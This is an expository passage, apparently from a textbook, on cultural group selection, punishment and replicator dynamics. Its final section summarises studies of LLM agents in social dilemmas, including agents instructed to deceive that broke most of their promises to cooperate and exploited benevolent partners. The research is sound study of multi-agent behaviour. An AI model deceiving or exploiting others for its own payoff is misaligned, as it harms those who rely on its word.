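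Punishment needs much less protection. When nearly everyone cooperates, punishers seldom have anyone to punish, so they earn only slightly less than people who cooperate but never punish. Weak conformity is then enough to preserve punishment, which in turn preserves cooperation.

In 2003, Robert Boyd, Herbert Gintis, Samuel Bowles and Peter Richerson built a simulation in which competition between groups protects punishment. *Model 11*, an online tutorial by Alex Mesoudi, re-creates it. The simulation starts with 128 groups, one of punishers and the rest of defectors. Cooperating lowers a person's payoff by 0.2. Punishers also cooperate, and a defector in a group made up almost entirely of punishers loses about 0.8. People copy others in proportion to earnings, and 1 per cent of the time they consider someone from another group. Occasionally two groups compete, and the one with fewer defectors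 is more likely to win and replace the other.

When everyone intends to cooperate but 2 per cent do not by mistake, punishing costs only about 0.004, a fiftieth of the cost of cooperating. Rare contests between groups can make up for a disadvantage that small. With groups of 32, the tutorial finds:

| version | people who cooperate in the long run |
|---|---|
| punishment and contests between groups | 70% |
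| no punishment | 10% |
| no contests between groups | 16% |
| 5 per cent copying from other groups | 42% |

Each figure comes from a single run, but the differences are large. Neither punishment nor group competition sustains much cooperation alone.

*Exploring the Evolution of Altruistic Punishment with a PDE Model* (Cooney, 2024) turns this simulation into a two-level replicator equation. When the group with more cooperators tends to win, the equation agrees with the simulation on how the costs and strength of punishment affect the outcome. When the group with the higher average payoff tends to win, harsher punishment can at first lower the long-run average payoff and raise it only once punishment is strong enough. Raising the cost of punishing can even increase the number of punishers, although everyone then earns less.

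*Cultural multilevel selection of institutions for sustainable social metabolism* uses the Price equation to separate selection between groups from selection within them, in a simulation where people harvest a renewable resource and copy larger, better-fed neighbours. When each neighbourhood had its own resource, selection between groups favoured restraint in 96 per cent of time intervals during the first half of the simulation, and selection within groups in only 12 per cent. Restraint spread, along with monitoring and rules that kept outsiders away. When everybody used one resource, both kinds of selection mostly worked against restraint, and the population collapsed in every run, after 123 steps on average. Competition between groups cannot protect a shared resource, because a restrained group leaves more for the others.

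Henrich distinguishes three ways a custom can spread between groups. Groups with a useful custom may have more children, as early farmers did, but spreading a custom this way takes millennia. They may also defeat or absorb other groups. Joseph Soltis, Boyd and Richerson estimated from data on groups in New Guinea that this would take 500 to 1,000 years. Or people may imitate members of more successful groups, which could take only decades.

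His main historical case is the Nuer and the Dinka in southern Sudan. They lived in similar environments with the same technology, but the Nuer had a kinship system that could unite far more people. Over about a century from 1820, the Nuer drove off, killed or absorbed many Dinka, and Nuer customs spread with them.

### Objections and replies

Smith accepts that groups compete and that their culture affects who wins, as the spread of farming and of states shows. The disagreement is about what makes people cooperate within groups. Early versions of the theory relied on people copying the majority even when doing so leaves them worse off, but Smith finds little evidence for this. In the experiments described earlier, people who looked at high earners cooperated less. People also adjust to circumstances without copying anyone, for example by cooperating more when they expect to meet again. Differences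 in cooperation between societies could therefore reflect different circumstances instead of different traditions.

The 2015 review *Why humans might help strangers* cites models suggesting that conformist copying makes helping harder to evolve, as Molleman and colleagues found when cooperation spreads from person to person. If blind copying reduced fitness, one would expect evolution to have produced more discerning learners.

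Henrich replies that people can rarely tell when conforming will lower their payoff. To recognise a cooperative dilemma, a person would need to know the payoff of each choice, and anyone who knew that would not need to copy others. This argument is weaker when people can easily see earnings, as they can in the experiments.

Boyd later answered that the theory does not need people to act against their own interests. In his account, groups with different stable arrangements compete, and members follow their group's rules because they would do worse by breaking them. If he is right, the objections to blind conformity do not apply to the theory, but it still needs evidence that people follow and enforce their group's rules. Smith reports that whether they do so varies. Among the Mukogodo of Kenya, for example, parents say they prefer sons but invest more in their daughters.

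Another objection is that group competition may be unnecessary. In *Group Cooperation without Group Selection*, Krasnow, Delton and colleagues (2015) argue that modest punishment can produce a great deal of cooperation without it. By contrast, cooperation fell to 16 per cent without contests between groups in the simulation by Boyd and his co-authors. But cooperating in that simulation benefits the group only by helping it win contests, so the result does not show that punishment would fail where cooperation has other benefits within the group.

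Evidence for cultural group selection has to show that groups have different customs and that some customs spread more than others. *Evidence of cultural group selection in territorial lobstering in Maine* suggests tracking which groups adopt a custom and when. Lobster crews can copy a radio when they see the antenna on a rival's boat. A good bookkeeping system is not visible to rivals, but it might still become common if crews without one went out of business.

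Handley and Mathew (2020), in *Human large-scale cooperation as a product of competition between cultural groups*, tested whether people are more willing to cooperate with members of culturally similar groups, as they should be if competition between groups shaped norms of cooperation. They asked 759 people from nine clans in four herding societies in Kenya about their norms and their willingness to cooperate with outsiders, and found that they were. The finding fits the theory, but people might also cooperate more readily with such groups because they understand them better or deal with them more often.

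## Replicator plots from measured payoffs of AI agents

Most of the payoffs so far came from games that a modeller had written down, but with AI agents, researchers can measure payoffs. A language-model agent is a program that uses a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, to choose its actions. It can play the same game hundreds of times, so researchers can tabulate what each type earns against each other type and put the table into the replicator equation.

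The method has four steps:

1. Choose the types. They are often the same model with different instructions.
2. Let every type play every type, including itself, many times. Three types make six pairings.
3. Average the results into a table, where aᵢⱼ is what type i earned against type j.
4. Calculate each type's expected payoff fᵢ(x) in every population state, put these payoffs into the equation and draw the flow on a strategy simplex.

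The table alone shows which corners are stable: type j's corner is if aⱼⱼ is the largest number in column j.

The agents in these experiments play games but do not copy one another, and no type's share changes. The plot therefore shows which types would spread if something outside the games, such as people choosing between AI assistants, favoured the higher earners in proportion to their payoffs.

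### Three personas, with and without messages

Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026), in *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games*, gave Google's Gemma 3 model three personas. The neutral one maximises its own payoff, the benevolent one avoids deceiving or exploiting others, and the deceptive one misleads others for its own benefit. Pairs played the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 for 30 rounds. Chance reversed each action 10 per cent of the time, so players could not tell a betrayal from an accident. Each pairing played 15 games in which the agents could send messages and 15 in which they could not. The paper prints one payoff table, which fits its results for the games with messages. In points per round:

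| | against neutral | against deceptive | against benevolent |
|---|---|---|---|
| a neutral agent earned | 2.33 | 1.55 | 1.84 |
| a deceptive agent earned | 1.69 | 1.45 | 1.63 |
| a benevolent agent earned | 2.34 | 1.68 | 1.90 |

When each type makes up a third of the population, the expected payoff is 1.91 for a neutral agent, 1.59 for a deceptive one and 1.97 for a benevolent one, with an average of 1.82. Their shares therefore change at rates of 0.028, −0.078 and 0.050, and the arrow points away from the deceptive corner and mostly towards the benevolent one. Benevolent agents have the highest payoff in every column, so they take over from any starting mix that includes them.

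Some of the payoff differences are tiny. Against neutral agents, benevolent agents earn only 0.01 more than neutral agents do. If benevolent agents start at 1 per cent of an otherwise neutral population, they need about 300 units of time to reach half.

To test how much their results depended on chance, Tirapongprasert and colleagues drew 2,000 random samples from their games, with replacement, and recalculated the payoff table for each. With messages, the benevolent corner was stable in 70 per cent of the samples. It is stable only if benevolent agents earn more among themselves (1.90) than neutral agents earn against them (1.84), and 15 games are too few to establish a gap of 0.06 reliably. Without messages, the neutral corner was stable in 86 per cent of samples and the deceptive corner in 26 per cent; one sample can have several stable corners. The colour of each arrow in their plots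 shows how often the samples agreed on its direction, which is more useful here than showing its speed.

Messages helped honest agents explain accidents. After mutual defection, neutral agents returned to cooperation 22 per cent of the time with messages and 9 per cent without. Deceptive agents broke 84 per cent of their promises to cooperate, and their games deteriorated into mutual defection.

The "benevolent" agents are named for their instructions, and with messages they intended to cooperate in only about a third of rounds. Against neutral agents, they earned 2.34 and their partners 1.84. Two players' payoffs in this game differ only when one defects against a cooperator, and then by 5. The gap of 0.50 therefore means that the benevolent agent's share of rounds as the lone defector was 10 percentage points higher than its neutral partner's. A population of benevolent agents earns less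 (1.90) than a population of neutral ones (2.33), so their takeover lowers the average payoff.

### Four players instead of two

Tirapongprasert and colleagues also had agents play in groups of four. In each round, an agent either harvests apples, which the harvesters share, or cleans up pollution, which earns nothing but keeps the apples growing. When agents could send messages, a lone deceptive agent among three benevolent ones earned 7.13 per round and its companions earned 1.38 each. Without messages, they earned 3.76 and 2.14.

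Deceptive agents can invade if they earn more than the members of all-benevolent groups, whether or not they earn more than the others in their own group. An all-benevolent group would need to earn a total of about 28.5 per round for its members to match 7.13 each, and none of the groups with a lone newcomer earned more than 11.5. Deceptive agents would therefore spread when rare, although they would die out according to the table for pairs.

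In a pair, an agent can respond to a cheat by defecting, but in the group, cleaning benefits everyone, so the others cannot withhold it from the cheat alone. The two games differ in more than the number of players, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of group size. But a table of pairwise payoffs doesn't include how a third or fourth agent changes play. For three types in groups of four, the replicator equation needs 30 payoffs instead of nine, one for each type with each of the ten possible combinations of companions.

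### Agents that read each other's programs

In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) had agents write programs to play for them. Each program received the opponent's program as input and could base its moves on that code. After ten rounds of play, both agents saw the results and each other's code, then wrote new programs. Each pairing had ten independent runs of ten such cycles.

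All agents used the model Kimi K2. Some were told only to maximise their payoff, some to do so without deception or exploitation, and some to deceive where it helped. They played the repeated prisoner's dilemma and the Coin Game, in which two players move around a grid. A player gains 1 for collecting a coin of its own colour and loses 2 when the opponent takes one.

In the Coin Game, every path on the simplex led to the plain payoff maximisers. In the prisoner's dilemma, the cooperative and deceptive corners were both stable, so the outcome depends on the starting state. Payoffs are probably lower at the deceptive corner. Every type generally earned most with cooperative partners, so deceivers earn more against cooperators than among themselves, and cooperators earn even more among themselves because the cooperative corner is stable. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner suggest that cooperation survives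 in the prisoner's dilemma because programs that copy the opponent's last move are effective and easy to write, while the Coin Game also requires reasoning about space.

A "type" here is an instruction, and the programs written under it changed from cycle to cycle. A second language model judged only 9.9 per cent of later programs to be unrelated to the opponent's previous program. Each payoff therefore includes ten cycles of adjustment to the same partner. In a well-mixed population, an agent would keep meeting new partners and might play differently.

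The simplex uses the average payoffs alone, so it doesn't show how easily another ten runs could make a stable corner unstable. (The paper also prints the equation without the brackets around the payoff difference, presumably by mistake, since the shares would then not add up to 1.)

### The same game in other units

Multiplying all payoffs by the same positive number does not change the direction of the replicator flow, so any resulting change in how agents play must have a cause outside the equation. In *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026) tested five commercial models on a ten-round prisoner's dilemma with penalties of 0, 2, 6 and 10, multiplied by ten factors between 0.01 and 1,000. Each model played against itself in five languages, with instructions to be cooperative or selfish, for a total of 10,000 games.

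| model | lowest cooperation rate at any scale | highest |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37% | 45% |
| Qwen3 235B | 40% | 49% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68% | 87% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 44% | 68% |
| Grok 4.20 | 27% | 91% |

For every model, the spread was larger than chance would produce. Grok cooperated least when the penalties were a hundredth of their original size and most when they were doubled. The models responded differently, so averaging across them hides much of the effect.

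Han and colleagues cannot tell which of several possible causes is responsible. Parts of the prompt, such as the story about a criminal interrogation, do not scale with the penalties. Models may process fractions differently because they rarely encounter payoffs below 1. Qwen also responded strangely to instructions, cooperating in 7 per cent of decisions when told to be cooperative and 80 per cent when told to be selfish. Han and colleagues think Qwen may have interpreted "cooperative" as cooperating with the interrogators.

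A measured payoff table depends on both the game's payoffs and the choices agents make when they see them. Rescaling the payoffs before the agents play can change their choices and therefore the direction of the flow, so a plot from games with payoffs of 0 to 5 may not hold for the same game with payoffs of 0 to 5,000.

The scale of payoffs can also matter when copying happens in a small population. Han and colleagues calculated what happens when 100 players choose among four simple rules and copy each other by the Fermi rule, under which players respond more strongly when payoffs are larger. Unconditional defection almost takes over as the stakes rise. The language models, taken together, defected unconditionally less often at high stakes. The two results are compatible because the models were not copying anyone.

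### Random starting states and the list of types

When a game has several stable states, one can estimate the size of their basins of attraction by drawing starting states at random, following the replicator equation from each, and counting how many paths end at each stable state. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) did this in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* for eight programs that read each other's code before playing a prisoner's dilemma. They derived the payoffs from proofs of how each program acts. One program cooperates only if it can find a proof, within a fixed length, that its opponent will cooperate with it.

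All 1,000 random starting populations ended in full cooperation, although universal defection is also an equilibrium. Duclaux and colleagues conclude from this, with 95 per cent confidence, that the basin of attraction of full cooperation covers at least 99.6 per cent of the simplex.

Then they added two programs, one of which cooperates with everyone except the proof-seeking cooperator. Unconditional defectors earn 3 against this newcomer, while the proof-seeking cooperator earns 0, which gives the defectors an advantage. The share of populations that reached full cooperation fell to 97.5 per cent, and most of the rest were still at universal defection when the calculation ended. The share returned to 100 per cent when they added two more programs, including a second proof-based cooperator with which the earlier newcomer cooperates.

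Duclaux and colleagues drew starting states uniformly from the simplex, so each region counts in proportion to its size. With eight programs, the chance that one of them starts with more than half the population is about 6 per cent, and the chance that one starts with more than 90 per cent is less than one in a million. A thousand draws will therefore almost never include a population in which nearly everyone uses one program and a few try another, which is how a new type of agent would usually arrive.

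Basins of attraction can change even when the equilibria stay the same. In *Hybrid Human-Agent Social Dilemmas in Energy Markets*, Perera, de Nijs and Garcia (2026) model two households that prefer to run an appliance at the same time but would save money by taking turns. The researchers calculate the payoffs from the model and run the two-population dynamics from 1,000 random starting points.

If the households give the next round about half the weight of the present one, most runs end without turn-taking. The household that gives way first then faces an average cost of 0.993 per round, barely below the 1 it would face if neither ever gave way. At a weight of 0.95, this cost falls to 0.769, and many more runs end in turn-taking. Perera and colleagues added a reward to the payoffs of agents that cooperate at some cost to themselves. This left the game's pure-strategy equilibria unchanged,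 but populations now converged to turn-taking at the lower weight too.

### Letting 512 users copy one another

One can simulate the copying instead of assuming that payoffs translate into growth. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) models 512 users of AI assistants. Each user has one of three models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite or GPT-5.4 Mini) and gives it either a "collective" or a "selfish" instruction, which makes six types. The models wrote 512 strategies for each type and game in advance and turned them into code.

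In each generation, users play four games of 20 rounds in random groups of 4 or 64. Each user then compares payoffs with another user chosen at random and copies that user's model and instruction with a probability given by the Fermi rule. Users cannot see each other's code, so someone who switches gets a random program of the new type. Occasionally a user changes model or instruction regardless of payoffs. Each simulation ran for 2,000 generations, and Willis and colleagues averaged the last 100 generations over 100 runs.

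They used three games. The first is a public goods game with a multiplier of 2. In the second, a collective-risk game, everyone gains 2 if at least half the group gives up 1. In the third, players harvest a shared resource that regrows unless they take too much. Welfare is 0 per cent at the lowest total payoff that the game allows and 100 per cent at the highest:

| game | collective users, groups of 4 | welfare | collective users, groups of 64 | welfare |
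|---|---|---|---|---|
| public goods | 40% | 65% | 11% | 4% |
| collective risk | 18% | 57% | 9% | 23% |
| shared resource | 56% | 91% | 19% | 15% |

In groups of 64, selfish types take over most of the population in all three games. Selfish GPT users alone make up 65 per cent of the population in the public goods game and 80 per cent in the collective-risk game. Welfare in the public goods game equals the share of moves that are contributions, so near-zero welfare means almost nobody contributes. In the collective-risk game, welfare of 23 per cent is close to the 24 per cent a group would get if nobody ever contributed.

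Selfish instructions do not always lead to poor results. When groups of four share a resource, 44 per cent of users are selfish, nearly all of them using Gemini, but welfare is still 91 per cent. In separate tests by Willis and colleagues, Gemini's programs managed the resource well in groups of four whatever instruction they were given.

Willis and colleagues attribute the better results in small groups to group selection, since a group of four is more likely to consist entirely of collective users, and such groups do well. This cannot fully explain the results in the public goods game, because if every program always contributed or never did, contributors in random groups would earn less on average than non-contributors at any group size. But the programs respond to how many others cooperated in the previous round. In a group of four, those that Claude and GPT wrote under the collective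 instruction resemble a rule of contributing if at least one of the three others contributed in the previous round. A single contributor can therefore sustain contributions in the group, as reciprocators do in a repeated public goods game. A contributor also loses less per round in a small group, 0.5 in a group of four compared with 0.97 in a group of 64.

The simulation is close to the replicator equation because payoffs lie between 0 and 1, and at this range and the chosen intensity of 1 the Fermi rule is nearly proportional to the payoff difference. Even at the largest possible gap, users move only about 8 per cent more slowly than under a strictly proportional rule. The results differ from a plot based on pairs mainly because the payoffs come from groups of the actual size, the population is finite, and users sometimes switch at random.

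Results change with the strength of selection, but Willis and colleagues found a greater risk of poor outcomes in large groups at every strength they tried. They still had to assume how users copy each other. In their model, users know how well a random peer is doing and switch freely, whereas real users may be loyal to a brand or care about things other than payoff.
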